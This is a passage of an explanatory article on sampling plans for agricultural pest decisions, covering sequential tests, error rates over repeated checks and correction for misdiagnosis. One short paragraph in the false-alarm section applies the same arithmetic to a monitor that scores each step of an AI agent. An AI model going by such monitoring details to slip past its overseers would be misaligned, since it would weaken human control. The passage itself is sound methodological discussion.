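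Anyone choosing between sampling plans needs these curves, but Binns and Nyrop complained that researchers often published the instructions for a plan without them. Figueiredo and colleagues calculated one for their tomato plan and tested the plan on data from fields they had not used to design it. Near the threshold, the plan led to more misses than they wanted, but they still considered it better than the existing plan.

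### Why errors near the threshold cost little

The grower is most likely to make a mistake when the density is close to the threshold, which is also where a mistake matters least. At the break-even density, spraying costs as much as it saves, so both decisions are equally good.

In the earlier example, a $30 spray saved $8 of crop per hectare for each larva per plant, so it broke even at 3.75 larvae per plant. The cost of a wrong decision grows with distance from that point. At four larvae, the spray would save $32, so failing to spray would cost the farmer only $2. At eight larvae, it would save $64, and the same mistake would cost $34.

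A plan should therefore be judged by its errors at densities where they are expensive. Suppose the cost of a mistake in the mite example is proportional to the distance between the true mean and five. The expected loss, which is this cost multiplied by the probability of a mistake, is then greatest at a true mean of about six. The grower is wrong less often there than at 5.1, but each mistake costs much more.

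Because the action threshold allows for pest growth, the damage from missing an infestation just above it also depends on how soon someone checks the block again.

### Samples that are not random

The calculations so far assume that the grower picks each leaf independently and at random from the whole block, which scouts rarely do.

A formula that Binns and Nyrop give for sampling in two stages, first trees and then leaves, shows how much it helps to spread the leaves over many trees:

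variance of sample mean = (variance within trees / total leaves) + (variance between trees / number of trees)

Suppose a quarter of the variance in the mite example is between trees. If the true mean is four and the grower takes one leaf from each of 25 trees, the chance of a false alarm is 15%, as before. If the grower takes five leaves from each of five trees, the chance rises to 23%. Taking more leaves from the same five trees would reduce the error from variation within trees, but not the error from variation between them. Even with an unlimited number of leaves from those five trees, the chance of a false alarm would be about 17%, still higher than with one leaf from each of 25 trees.

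#### Walking a single path

A single path through the field can work well if it crosses the whole site. In *A Simulation Approach to Assessing Sampling Strategies for Insect Pests*, Carleton, Heard and Silk (2013) studied the balsam gall midge, a fly whose larvae cause the needles of Christmas trees to swell and drop. They surveyed 100 or 200 trees on each of seven farms in New Brunswick, Canada, then used a computer to draw smaller samples from those trees in different ways.

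Visiting trees in an order convenient for the field crew gave estimates about as good as random sampling. Walking straight strips along the longest dimension of the stand gave better estimates than either. On four of the seven farms, nearby trees had similar levels of damage, and this similarity typically extended over about half the length of the site. A long strip crosses both lightly and heavily infested areas, while a short walk near the gate could stay within one of them.

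#### Field edges

Many insects gather at the edges of fields and orchards. A review by the entomologists Nguyen and Nansen concluded that this should considerably affect how people sample, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division. Suppose the outer fifth of an orchard has eight mites per leaf and the rest has three, for an overall mean of four. A grower who takes all 25 leaves from the edge will spray about 97% of the time, and one who takes them all from the interior will almost never spray.

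A grower could sample the edge and the interior in proportion to their size, but the overall mean may be the wrong thing to measure here, because only the edge needs spraying. Nguyen and Nansen suggest that growers could often treat the edges alone.

Some sampling plans leave out the edge of the field. Figueiredo and colleagues told their observers to walk 10 to 20 metres in before choosing the first plant in each row. This avoids overstating the average, but the scout may be late to notice a pest that arrives from outside.

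#### Differences between observers

Two people can also count the same leaves differently. Binns and Nyrop list observer bias and the time of day among the effects that researchers need to study. Suppose one scout overlooks a fifth of the mites, which has the same effect as raising the cut-off from 5 to 6.25. At a true mean of six, a careful scout would fail to recommend spraying 22% of the time, and this scout would fail 58% of the time. A larger sample would raise the 58%, because the scout's average would tend to be closer to 4.8, which is below the cut-off of 5.

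Noise flattens the operating characteristic curve around the threshold, while bias shifts the whole curve to one side. Training scouts, or occasionally having two of them count the same leaves, is likely to help more than counting more leaves, which doesn't correct bias.

### The case for studying thresholds instead

Nyrop and colleagues used the operating characteristic curve in 1999 to argue that researchers were wrong to focus on describing a pest's distribution more precisely. Growers usually need only to classify the pest's density, so a more precise description is useful only if it changes how often they make the right decision.

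Nyrop and colleagues observed that the curve is "frequently robust" to large changes in the sampling distribution and the sample size. In the mite example, a grower using the 25-leaf rule sprays 78% of the time when the true mean is six. That figure would fall only to 71% if the variance between leaves were twice as large as Taylor's law predicts, or if the grower sampled half as many leaves.

The critical density, around which the plan classifies the population, has a much larger influence. Michigan State University's recommended range is five to seven mites per leaf. If the true mean is six, choosing seven instead of five would reduce the probability of spraying from 78% to 22%.

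Nyrop and colleagues concluded that researchers should put more effort into finding the densities at which action is needed and designing guides that growers will use.

The claim about the critical density is true almost by definition, because moving the cut-off moves the whole curve. It supports the conclusion only if researchers are unsure where the critical density lies. The alfalfa weevil simulation and the spread of published mite thresholds suggest that they are unsure for many pests.

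Carleton and colleagues provide some empirical support for the claim about robustness. On their seven farms, k varied nearly fourfold and was very hard to estimate. Even on the farm where estimation worked best, estimates from samples of 20 trees differed by a factor of 11. But random samples of 25 to 40 trees led to the correct decision more than 90% of the time, with few exceptions. One exception was a farm where 7.02% of needles were damaged and the threshold was 7%. The researchers suggest acting slightly below the threshold to handle such cases. They judged each decision against the trees they had surveyed, not every tree on the farm, so the real error rates would be somewhat higher.

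Researchers still put considerable effort into estimating k. *Sampling Strategies for Diceraeus melacanthus in Early Maize* (2026) estimated it for a stink bug from 2,480 sampling points. *Optimizing Corn Crop Protection* (2024) used k to calculate how many samples are needed to estimate corn leafhopper density to within a chosen error of between 5% and 25%. In the mite example, at five mites per leaf, reducing the standard error from 25% to 10% of the mean increases the required sample from 20 leaves to 125. If the true density is far from the threshold, the extra 105 leaves will almost never change the decision.

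#### When the distribution does matter

Some mistakes about the distribution distort the curve. Treating clumped mites as if they followed a Poisson distribution understates the variance nearly sixfold at a mean of four, and makes a 15% chance of a false alarm look like 0.6%. A researcher needs at least a rough idea of how strongly a pest clumps, even if the exact value of k matters little.

Robustness can also fail when a rule relies on an assumed distribution, as when growers estimate the mean number of mites per leaf from the proportion of leaves infested. If 80% of leaves are infested and the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, the mean is four mites per leaf when the dispersion parameter k is one, but 12 when k is 0.5. An error in k therefore moves the effective threshold. Binns and Nyrop (1992), in *Algorithms for Computing Operating Characteristic and Average Sample Number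 Functions*, found that plans of this kind for European red mite had poor robustness. Counting only leaves with more than a set number of mites improved robustness significantly. For a threshold of five mites per leaf, they recommended counting leaves with more than six.

A rule can similarly depend on an assumed variance. Nyrop and Simmons give the example of a plan that classifies a population as below five if the mean of ten counts is less than 3.76. If the standard deviation is two, as the plan's designer assumed, the plan should misclassify a population with a true mean of six only 0.02% of the time. But if the standard deviation rises to four at the higher density, the error rate is 3.8%.

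Clumping can even affect where the threshold should be. In the earlier example of a crop that tolerates two larvae per plant, each further larva reduced yield by 0.05 tonnes per hectare. With three larvae on every plant, the loss is 0.05 tonnes. If half the plants have six larvae and the other half have none, the mean is still three, but the loss doubles to 0.1 tonnes, because the empty plants' unused tolerance doesn't reduce the damage to the others. For a crop like this, a researcher can't find the right threshold without knowing how the pests are distributed.

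## Sampling until the answer is clear, once or through a season

The 25-leaf rule requires the same work in every block, although a few leaves would be enough to decide in a block that is nearly clean or badly infested. Sequential sampling avoids the extra work by letting the grower either make a decision or pick another leaf after each one. The grower needs a rule for when to stop, because reconsidering after every leaf increases the risk of a wrong decision based on random variation.

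The best-known rule comes from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). According to *Sequential sampling for pest control programs* (Boivin and Vincent, 1983), it worked so well for checking military equipment during the Second World War that the United States kept it secret until 1945. Forest entomologists began using it about ten years later.

### Wald's test

Suppose the action threshold is five mites per leaf. The designer of the test first chooses two densities, one on each side of the threshold, such as four and six.

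The designer then sets two error rates. Alpha is the probability of spraying when the true mean is four, and beta is the probability of not spraying when it is six. Suppose both are 10%.

After each leaf, the grower calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the counts so far if the true mean is six, divided by their probability if it is four. The grower sprays as soon as the ratio reaches (1 − beta)/alpha, which is 9 here, and decides not to spray as soon as it falls to beta/(1 − alpha), which is 1/9. While the ratio is between these limits, the grower picks another leaf.

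Taylor's law gives a k of 0.95 for the Quebec mites at the threshold. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution with that k, each new leaf multiplies the ratio by 0.72, and each mite on the leaf multiplies it by 1.068. A leaf with four or fewer mites therefore lowers the ratio, and a leaf with five or more raises it. The table shows an invented example.

| Leaf | Mites on this leaf | Total so far | Likelihood ratio |
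|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 14 | 23 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 25 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 21 | 46 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 52 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 17 | 69 | 10.0 |

The ratio passes 9 at the seventh leaf, so the grower stops and sprays.

The stopping values follow from the error rates. Any series of counts that ends in a spray is at least nine times as probable at a mean of six as at a mean of four, so the overall chance of spraying must also be at least nine times as high at six. A 90% chance at six and a 10% chance at four give a ratio of exactly nine.

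The rule reduces to two limits on the total mite count, so the grower doesn't have to calculate ratios in the orchard. After n leaves, the grower sprays if the total is above about 4.9n + 33 and decides not to if it is below about 4.9n − 33. Even if every leaf is clean, the grower must check seven before deciding not to spray. But a single leaf with 39 mites would trigger a spray, so a designer worried about small local outbreaks might also set a minimum number of leaves.

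The designer has to be careful not to swap the two error rates. Boivin and Vincent argue that misses cost more than false alarms and should have the lower rate, so for an apple pest they choose 10% for misses and 20% for false alarms. But their formulas swap the two, and a grower who used their table would miss outbreaks about twice as often as Boivin and Vincent intended.

### How many leaves the test takes

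The number of leaves varies from one sample to the next, so designers plot its average at each true density. This is the average sample number. For the mite example, Wald's approximate formulas give these figures:

| True mean (mites per leaf) | Average number of leaves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 4.9 | 37 |
| 6 | 24 |
| 10 | 6 |

The true averages are somewhat higher because the last leaf usually puts the total past the line, not exactly on it. This overshoot also usually makes the true error rates lower than alpha and beta.

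A fixed sample with the same error rates at four and six would need about 51 leaves in every block. Boivin and Vincent report that Wald's test typically needs 47% to 63% fewer samples than an equally reliable fixed-size plan, and up to 79% fewer. A grower who switched from the 25-leaf rule to this test would make fewer mistakes, but would have to take more leaves when the density was close to the threshold.

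According to Binns and Nyrop, no other sequential test with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average at the two chosen densities. But the test needs many more samples when those densities are closer together. Choosing 4.5 and 5.5 instead of four and six would raise the peak from 37 leaves to about 150. A wide gap means accepting frequent mistakes near the threshold, which is often sensible because those mistakes do little harm.

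Wald's test also requires a model of how the pests are distributed in which only the mean is unknown. For clumped pests, designers usually assume that k is constant, although in mites k rises with density. Binns and Nyrop say that even large changes in k sometimes have little effect on the error rates, and advise designers to check the effect by simulation before rejecting the test.

### Iwao's method

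The Japanese ecologist Iwao proposed an alternative in 1975 that needs only the variance at the threshold. The designer calculates the range in which the total count would usually fall if the true mean were exactly at the threshold, and the grower stops when the total leaves that range. With a threshold T, a variance V at the threshold, and a 95% range, the limits after n leaves are

nT ± 1.96 × √(nV)

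In the mite example, V is about 31, so Iwao's limits are roughly 5n ± 11√n. They spread apart as the sample grows, while Wald's stay parallel. For the first eight leaves, Iwao's upper limit is easier to cross than Wald's.

Boivin and Vincent preferred Iwao's method because it doesn't require a model of the pest's distribution and compares the population with the threshold itself instead of with two densities around it. They also believed that its error rates were known, but a year later Nyrop and Simmons showed that the real rates are much higher than the nominal ones.

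The 95% range assumes that the grower checks the total once, after a sample of fixed size. In practice, the grower checks after every leaf and stops the first time the total is out of range. Nyrop and Simmons considered a population with a true mean of 4.7, a variance of 10 and a threshold of 5. The method should wrongly classify this population as above the threshold less than 2.5% of the time. The chance of this error rose from 2.0% after one observation to 3.3% after two, because some samples within the limits after the first observation crossed the upper limit after the second. In simulations that allowed up to 25 observations, the error rate was 8.6%.

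Those simulated counts followed a normal distribution with constant variance, so repeated checking was the only cause of the extra errors. Real pest counts are skewed, and their variance rises with the mean, which makes the nominal error rates even less reliable. Making the grower take 20 samples before applying the limits helped only slightly.

Nyrop and Simmons recommended that designers find the method's real error rates by simulation and judge them by the cost of mistakes, not that growers abandon the method. For example, an error rate of 8.6% may be acceptable at a mean of 4.7, which is so close to the threshold that an unnecessary spray would cost little. *Sequential Sampling* (2013), a textbook chapter for ecologists, still teaches Iwao's method and gives the same advice.

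### Stopping without an answer

If the true density is close to the threshold, the total can stay between the two limits for a long time, so designers set a maximum sample size. *Sequential Sampling* suggests setting this maximum to the fixed sample size that would give the same error rates, about 51 leaves in the mite example.

The grower still has to decide what to do at that point. Boivin and Vincent report that earlier researchers suggested either accepting the decision with the nearer limit or sampling again later. For a single decision, the choice between these options matters little, because a block that is still unclear after 51 leaves is probably near the threshold, where spraying and waiting are about equally good.

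Early stopping can also be a problem, because a grower who starts beside the gravel road, where mites appear first, might cross the upper limit after seven leaves and never sample the rest of the block. Binns and Nyrop describe variable-intensity sampling as a way to prevent this. The grower visits every site in the plan, takes the maximum number of leaves at the first one, and then takes fewer at later sites if the running mean is far from the threshold. This saves less walking than Wald's test, and the grower may need a programmable calculator to work out how many leaves to take next.

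Double sampling is simpler because the grower doesn't have to check a table after every leaf. The grower takes a first batch of leaves and collects a second only if the first is inconclusive. In one plan that Binns and Nyrop discuss, each batch had 25 leaves. They calculate that batches of 15 and 35 would perform about as well and need 10% to 20% fewer leaves on average, because the grower could often stop after 15.

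Sequential sampling only makes sense if the grower can count as they go. *Sequential Sampling* uses plankton sampling on an ocean cruise as an example of where it is unsuitable. Researchers usually count the samples after returning to shore, and collecting them costs far more than counting them, so it is better to fix the number of samples in advance.

### A Bayesian test for tomato leafminer

Wald's test compares two densities, but a grower wants to know whether the density is above or below one threshold. Rincon, McCabe and Crowder (2025) designed a direct test of this in *Sequential testing of complementary hypotheses about population density*. They tried it on the tomato leafminer, a moth whose larvae tunnel through tomato leaves, using a threshold of nine larvae per plant.

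The scout starts with a prior, the probability before sampling that the density is nine or more. After checking each plant, the scout updates this probability using Bayes' theorem, and stops when it rises above 99% or falls below 1%. If time runs out first, the scout can still weigh the latest probability against the costs of the two errors.

Rincon and colleagues compared this with a Wald test with densities of eight and ten and with alpha and beta set to 10%. They simulated counts at 13 densities, from one to 13 larvae per plant, and ran each setting 1,000 times. The neutral prior was 50%. The right prior was 10% when the true density was below nine and 90% when it was above, and the wrong prior was the reverse. The table shows averages across the densities.

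| Test | All wrong decisions | False alarms (density below 9) | Misses (density 9 or more) | Plants sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 5.2% | 1.2% | 12% | 13.85 |
| Bayesian, right prior | 7.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 4.4 |
| Bayesian, neutral prior | 11% | 16% | 3.0% | 5.5 |
| Bayesian, wrong prior | 19% | 24% | 9.3% | 6.3 |

The Bayesian test needed less than half as many plants but made more mistakes overall, because false alarms rose by more than misses fell. Rincon and colleagues accept this because a missed pest problem costs more than an unnecessary spray, and because the test saves so much sampling.

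The comparison makes the reduction in misses look more valuable than it is. At exactly nine larvae, Wald's test should lead to a decision not to spray about half the time, and the comparison counts each of those decisions as a miss. At ten larvae, the test should miss about 10% of the time, by design. Averaged over the five densities from nine to 13, these two rates alone give the 12% in the table. Most of the misses that the Bayesian test avoids are therefore at the threshold, where they cost very little.

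Many of the extra false alarms also do little harm, since they tend to occur at densities up to 30% below the threshold. They matter more if the spray also kills natural enemies. The main benefit is less sampling, but Rincon and colleagues tried only one version of Wald's test. A version with densities of seven and 11 would also have needed far fewer plants, and it isn't clear which test would then have done better.

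Stricter stopping values did not solve the false-alarm problem. When Rincon and colleagues required a probability above 99.95% or below 0.05% before stopping, sampling almost doubled, but the false-alarm rate with a neutral prior stayed at about 16%. That is too high for a test that reports near certainty, and they attribute the problem to skewed counts.

The test's updating method may also contribute. After each plant, the test carries forward the probability that the density is above nine, but goes back to treating all densities on each side of nine as equally likely. If the first five plants suggest a density of about seven, the test does not use that estimate when it interprets the sixth. When counts are taken together as a group, however, it applies the same density to all of them. This would help explain why Rincon and colleagues found that the problem shrinks as groups get larger.

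### Counting infested leaves

A grower can also save time on each leaf by recording only whether it has mites. This presence-absence sampling works with Wald's test, which then compares two proportions of infested leaves instead of two mean counts. But the proportion is a poor guide to density once most leaves have mites. With the Quebec values, an increase in the mean from 3.5 to 7.5 mites per leaf raises the proportion of infested leaves only from about 74% to 91%.

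The usual remedy is to count a leaf only if it has more mites than a set number, called the tally threshold. With a tally threshold of seven, the proportion of leaves that count rises from about 14% to 38% over the same range of densities.

Binns and Nyrop calculated how much difference this makes for Quebec orchards. They used Wald's test with densities of 3.5 and 7.5, and set alpha and beta to either 20% or 1%. The table shows the true densities at which a grower following each plan would decide not to spray 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. In a good plan, these densities are close together.

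| | Any mite, 20% error rates | Any mite, 1% error rates | More than seven mites, 20% error rates | More than seven mites, 1% error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spray 90% of the time | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| No spray 50% of the time | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| No spray 10% of the time | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| Highest average number of leaves | 20 | 122 | 8 | 80 |

When a leaf counted as infested if it had any mites, reducing the error rates from 20% to 1% increased the sample from about 20 leaves to 122 but barely improved the decisions. The range of densities in which the grower could easily decide either way narrowed from 2.2–9.3 to 2.5–8.5. When a leaf counted only if it had more than seven mites, the same reduction in error rates narrowed the range from 2.8–8.7 to 4.3–6.2, and the grower needed at most 80 leaves on average.

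The extra leaves did so little in the first case because the strength of clumping varies between orchards, which Binns and Nyrop allowed for in their calculation. Sampling more leaves gives a more precise estimate of the proportion infested, but the same proportion can still correspond to different densities. At a mean of five mites per leaf, 74% of leaves are infested if k is 0.6 and 88% if k is 1.4, but about 23% have more than seven mites with either k.

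The higher tally threshold makes some leaves slower to check, since the scout may have to count up to eight mites. But most leaves near the action threshold have fewer than that.

### Checking repeatedly through a season

Mites can multiply at any time during the summer, so a grower who decides not to spray in June has to check again. The interval between checks then becomes part of the rule.

#### Three-way plans

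In *Tripartite classification and adaptive frequency classification sampling plans for monitoring*, Nyrop and van der Werf (1994) tested plans in which each sample leads to a decision to treat now, sample again in seven days, or wait 14 days to sample again. They designed the plans for red mites on New York apples, with thresholds of 2.5 mites per leaf in June, 5 in July and 7.5 after that.

The grower runs two Wald tests on the same leaves. In July, one tests whether the density is above five mites per leaf, and the other whether it is above two. Mites in New York orchards increased by an average of 6.5% a day, or about 2.5 times in 14 days. A population below two will therefore usually stay below five for two weeks, so the grower can safely wait that long. If the density is between two and five, the grower returns after a week. By then a population that was just under five could have passed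 seven, but the thresholds leave some room for this because they are meant to keep mites below about 15 per leaf.

Nyrop and van der Werf simulated populations that started at 0.1 mites per leaf and grew by 3% to 14% a day. Their sampling plans led to treatment before the density exceeded about 15 mites per leaf, and raising the maximum sample from 25 leaves to 100 made little difference.

They also tested a second type of plan, in which the grower uses an estimate of the density to set the next visit one to four weeks ahead. This plan needed fewer visits but more leaves at each. They considered it more economical, since travelling to an orchard usually takes longer than picking a few more leaves.

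#### False alarms add up

Both types of plan led to too much spraying when mites stayed just below the threshold all season, as they might when predators keep them in check. In simulations with up to 50 leaves per visit, Nyrop and van der Werf found that a population 30% below the threshold had a 42% chance of treatment under the three-way plan and an 87% chance under the second plan.

Each further check adds to the risk of an unnecessary spray, because a decision not to spray lasts only until the next check, while a spray can't be undone. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. At a steady mean of four mites per leaf, the 25-leaf rule gives a false alarm 15% of the time, so ten weekly checks would lead to at least one unnecessary spray about 80% of the time. In an orchard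 where predators were holding the mites at four per leaf, that spray might kill the predators and cause an outbreak.

Misses, on the other hand, become less serious with regular checks, because they usually mean only a week's delay. The 25-leaf rule misses a population of six mites per leaf 22% of the time. At 6.5% growth a day, that population reaches about 9.5 per leaf a week later, when the grower will almost certainly catch it. A cut-off that balances the two errors for a single check is therefore too low for a season of checks.

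One solution is to raise the thresholds. When Nyrop and van der Werf raised those in the second plan by 20%, the chance of treating the population that stayed 30% below the original thresholds fell from 87% to about 30%. But treatment sometimes came later, and for two of the simulated growing populations, the density at treatment exceeded 17 mites per leaf in the worst 5% of cases.

Keeping the total chance of a false alarm to 5% over ten checks would require a much larger change, because each check could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.5%. For a steady population of four mites per leaf, the 25-leaf rule would then need a cut-off of about 6.5 mites per leaf, and a single check would miss a population of seven mites per leaf about 35% of the time.

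These calculations assume that errors on different visits are independent, but a scout who always mistakes predators for pest mites will make a similar error every week. False alarms are then concentrated in orchards with many predators, and the first check may already produce most of them.

The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that scores every step an AI agent takes. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, a run of 1,000 independent steps has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Betting tests for AI agents are one way to limit that overall chance, however many steps the monitor scores.

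#### Testing against an outbreak trajectory

Another way to limit false alarms is to combine the counts from all visits in a single test. In 1984, Pedigo and van Schaik developed a method for this, time-sequential sampling, to predict outbreaks of the green cloverworm on soybeans. As Rincon and colleagues describe it, researchers first work out how many moths to expect in traps at each of nine visits in an outbreak year and in an ordinary year. The scout then checks the traps every two or three days and runs a version of Wald's test in which the two expected catches change from visit to visit. The scout carries the evidence forward, so alpha applies to the whole series of visits rather than to each one. Visits carry more weight when the two expected catches are further apart.

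Binns and Nyrop simulated a test of this kind for distinguishing a population that grows by 4% a day from one that grows by 7%. The scout took 20 samples every five days, and the nominal error rates, alpha and beta, were both 20%. The actual error rates were well below that. The test wrongly signalled an outbreak for 5% of the slower populations and missed 12% of the faster ones. It took about five visits for the slower populations and between four and five for the faster ones, or roughly three weeks. They ran only 100 simulations for each growth rate, so the percentages are approximate.

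Combining visits works only if the population changes smoothly and roughly follows one of the expected trajectories. If a storm kills most of the pests halfway through the season, the earlier counts still influence the result but are of little use for judging the current danger. Binns and Nyrop advise treating each visit separately in such cases.

Rincon and colleagues also compared their Bayesian test with the 1984 method on the cloverworm. They simulated populations between the ordinary and outbreak trajectories, and used each method to identify those past the midpoint. Averaged over samples of 5, 10, 20 and 30 traps, the 1984 method was wrong 11% of the time and the Bayesian test with a neutral prior was wrong 17% of the time. Both needed about 3.2 visits. The Bayesian test had a higher false-alarm rate (20%, compared with 6.9% for the 1984 method) and a similar miss rate (15%, compared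 with 14%).

The number of traps explains much of the difference. With a neutral prior, the Bayesian test's error rate ranged from 27% to 10% depending on the number of traps, while the 1984 method's stayed between 11% and 12%. Rincon and colleagues conclude that their test is better for grouped samples like these, especially with a correct prior and many traps. A correct prior reduced the average number of visits to 2.75, but the error rate was still 15%. For a scout with only five traps and no reliable prior, the 1984 method is the better choice.

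#### Cumulative-sum charts

A test that gives old counts full weight can be slow to detect a change. Binns and Nyrop had this problem when they tried to update a model of a pest population through the season, because the early estimates kept too much influence. They suggested giving older data less weight, as in industrial quality control. One tool from that field, the cumulative-sum chart, discards old evidence when it no longer indicates a problem. At each check, the inspector subtracts a reference value from the new measurement and adds the result to a running sum. The inspector resets the sum to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alarm if it passes a set limit. This is like restarting Wald's test each time the result is to do nothing. A long quiet period therefore doesn't offset a later rise, and several slightly high counts in a row can trigger an alarm even if no single one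 would. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but real changes slower to detect. Suppose the measurements are independent and normally distributed, and the reference value is half a standard deviation above the usual mean. With a limit of four standard deviations, false alarms occur about once in 336 checks on average, and it takes about 8.4 checks to detect a rise of one standard deviation. With a limit of five, false alarms occur about once in 930 checks, and detection takes about 10.4.

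## When the diagnosis itself can be wrong

The sampling plans described so far assume that each observation is correct. Taking a larger sample doesn't correct diagnostic error. When diagnoses are unreliable, the grower has to move the cut-off, which requires knowing how often the scout is wrong.

### How errors change the observed share

Suppose a grower should treat a field if more than 10% of the plants have a leaf disease. In this field only 5% have it, so treatment isn't worthwhile. A scout recognises 90% of the diseased plants but also mistakes 10% of the healthy ones for diseased, perhaps because a nutrient deficiency causes similar spots.

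Of every 1,000 plants, 50 are diseased, and the scout reports 45 of them. The other 950 are healthy, and the scout reports 95 of those as well. That makes 140 reports, or 14% of the plants. In general, if Se is the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and p the true share of diseased plants, the observed share q is

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

If the grower treats whenever the scout reports more than 10%, a larger sample makes the decision worse. The table shows how often the grower would treat this field unnecessarily.

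| Plants examined | Treat above 10% | Treat above 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70% | 27% |
| 100 | 84% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

In a sample of 1,000 plants, almost exactly 14% are diagnosed as diseased, so the grower almost always treats. Even in a field with no disease, about 10% would be diagnosed as diseased, which is right at the cut-off.

The right-hand column uses a corrected cut-off. If 100 of every 1,000 plants were diseased, the scout would report 90 of them as diseased, along with 90 of the 900 healthy plants, for a total of 18%. The grower should therefore compare the scout's figure with 18%, although the action threshold is still 10%. With this cut-off, a larger sample improves the decision again.

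Sampling noise and diagnostic error also interact in real tests. *A Bayesian approach to assess the accuracy of a diagnostic test* evaluated a test for the fungus *Sclerotinia sclerotiorum* that used flowers collected from each plot. Accuracy depended on the number of flowers, but collecting more than 40 per plot was unnecessary. The errors that remained at that point presumably had causes other than sample size.

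### Correcting the estimate

Solving the same equation for p gives an estimate of the true share, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the field above, this is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 5%. Comparing this estimate with 10% is the same as comparing the scout's figure with 18%. The correction fails when Se + Sp = 1, because the scout is then as likely to report a healthy plant as diseased as to report a diseased one, so the reports contain no information about the field.

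The main weakness of the Rogan-Gladen estimator is that it requires values for the test's sensitivity and specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had compared a rapid test commonly used in the region with a laboratory test. The rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections (94.1% sensitivity) and gave a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people (96.9% specificity). With these figures, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

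The standard error is larger than the estimate mainly because the specificity estimate comes from only 32 people. The corrected prevalence would have been about −1% if one more of them had tested positive, and 5.7% if none had. Surveying more people would hardly reduce the standard error, which would still be about 3.3 points with an unlimited sample.

A grower with a low action threshold has the same problem. If the scout's specificity is really 95%, not 90%, the right cut-off is 13.5%, and a grower who keeps using 18% won't treat until about 15% of the plants are diseased. The same mistake about sensitivity would move the cut-off by only half a point. When most plants are healthy, errors on healthy plants affect the total much more than errors on diseased ones, so a grower who can check only one kind of error should usually check how often the scout reports healthy plants as diseased.

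Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper included a variance formula for cases where researchers have estimated the test's accuracy from data, and Edwards and colleagues use it. So Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, are only partly fair when they object that the Rogan–Gladen estimator treats this accuracy as known with certainty. But the formula does not solve the problem. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, simulated about a million surveys and found that the 95% confidence intervals from four traditional methods, including Rogan and Gladen's own, contained the true prevalence much less than 95% of the time.

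A newer confidence interval by Lang and Reiczigel did achieve about 95%, and so did a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values for sensitivity, specificity and prevalence and narrows all three as data come in. Both produced wider intervals than the traditional methods, as they should when the test's accuracy is uncertain.

In 4% of the simulated surveys, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was below zero or above 100%. Researchers usually round these estimates to 0% or 100%, but Flor and colleagues suggest treating them as a warning that the test's accuracy figures may not fit the survey. They cite an Australian study of a stomach bacterium, where the correction would have given a negative prevalence in two age groups.

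Accuracy figures may not apply in the field because they come from easier cases. A scout who practises on plants with advanced symptoms may miss early ones, and an identification app that does well on sharp photographs may do worse on blurred ones. Flor and colleagues stress that researchers need to measure accuracy on cases representative of the field, whichever method they use afterwards.

### What a positive result means

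The scout is right about 90% of diseased plants and 90% of healthy ones. But in the field where 5% of plants are diseased, only 45 of the scout's 140 reports are correct, a positive predictive value of 32%. If the grower pulled up every reported plant, about two-thirds of them would be healthy.

Bayes' rule gives this figure directly, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is

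odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability in true cases divided by its probability in non-cases. For a positive result, it is Se / (1 − Sp), and for a negative result, it is (1 − Se) / Sp. Here, a positive report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of 32%. A negative report has a ratio of 1/9, so the probability falls from 5% to 0.6%. Wald's sequential test uses the same kind of ratio, multiplied over a series of leaves.

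#### The eyespot rule

Bayes' rule also applies to predictions about whole fields. *Deriving Decision Rules* (Yuen, 2006) describes a rule for eyespot, a fungal disease that attacks the base of wheat stems. The rule is to spray if more than 20% of the shoots are infected at an early growth stage. Treatment turned out to be justified in 41 of 58 fields. The rule recommended spraying 28 of those 41, and also 10 of the 17 fields where treatment was not justified.

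The sensitivity is therefore 28/41, or 68%, and the false-alarm rate is 10/17, or 59%. Their ratio, the positive likelihood ratio, is about 1.2, so a recommendation to spray is almost as common in fields that don't need it as in fields that do. The negative likelihood ratio is about 0.77.

Before using the rule, a farmer with a field like these would estimate a 71% chance that it needs treatment. A recommendation to spray raises this to 74%, and a recommendation not to spray lowers it to 65%. Few farmers would change their minds over such a small difference. With only 58 fields, the results are also consistent with the rule having no predictive value.

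The people who examined the shoots in this example may have counted the infected ones perfectly, and early infection may have been a poor guide to later damage. The sensitivity and specificity of a field-level rule depend on sampling noise, misidentification and everything that happens between the inspection and the harvest.

Governments sometimes adopt such rules without testing them. In a paper published alongside *The application of decision theory in pest and disease management*, Yuen described a Swedish scheme that gave wheat fields points for eyespot risk factors such as dense foliage, weather and the previous crop. The scheme's author said it was of limited use for deciding on fungicides, but the Swedish agriculture ministry required farmers to use it to qualify for a subsidy for environmentally friendly farming. When Yuen plotted the points against the disease in fields from 1987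 and 1988, he found that they predicted very little.

#### Rare and common pests

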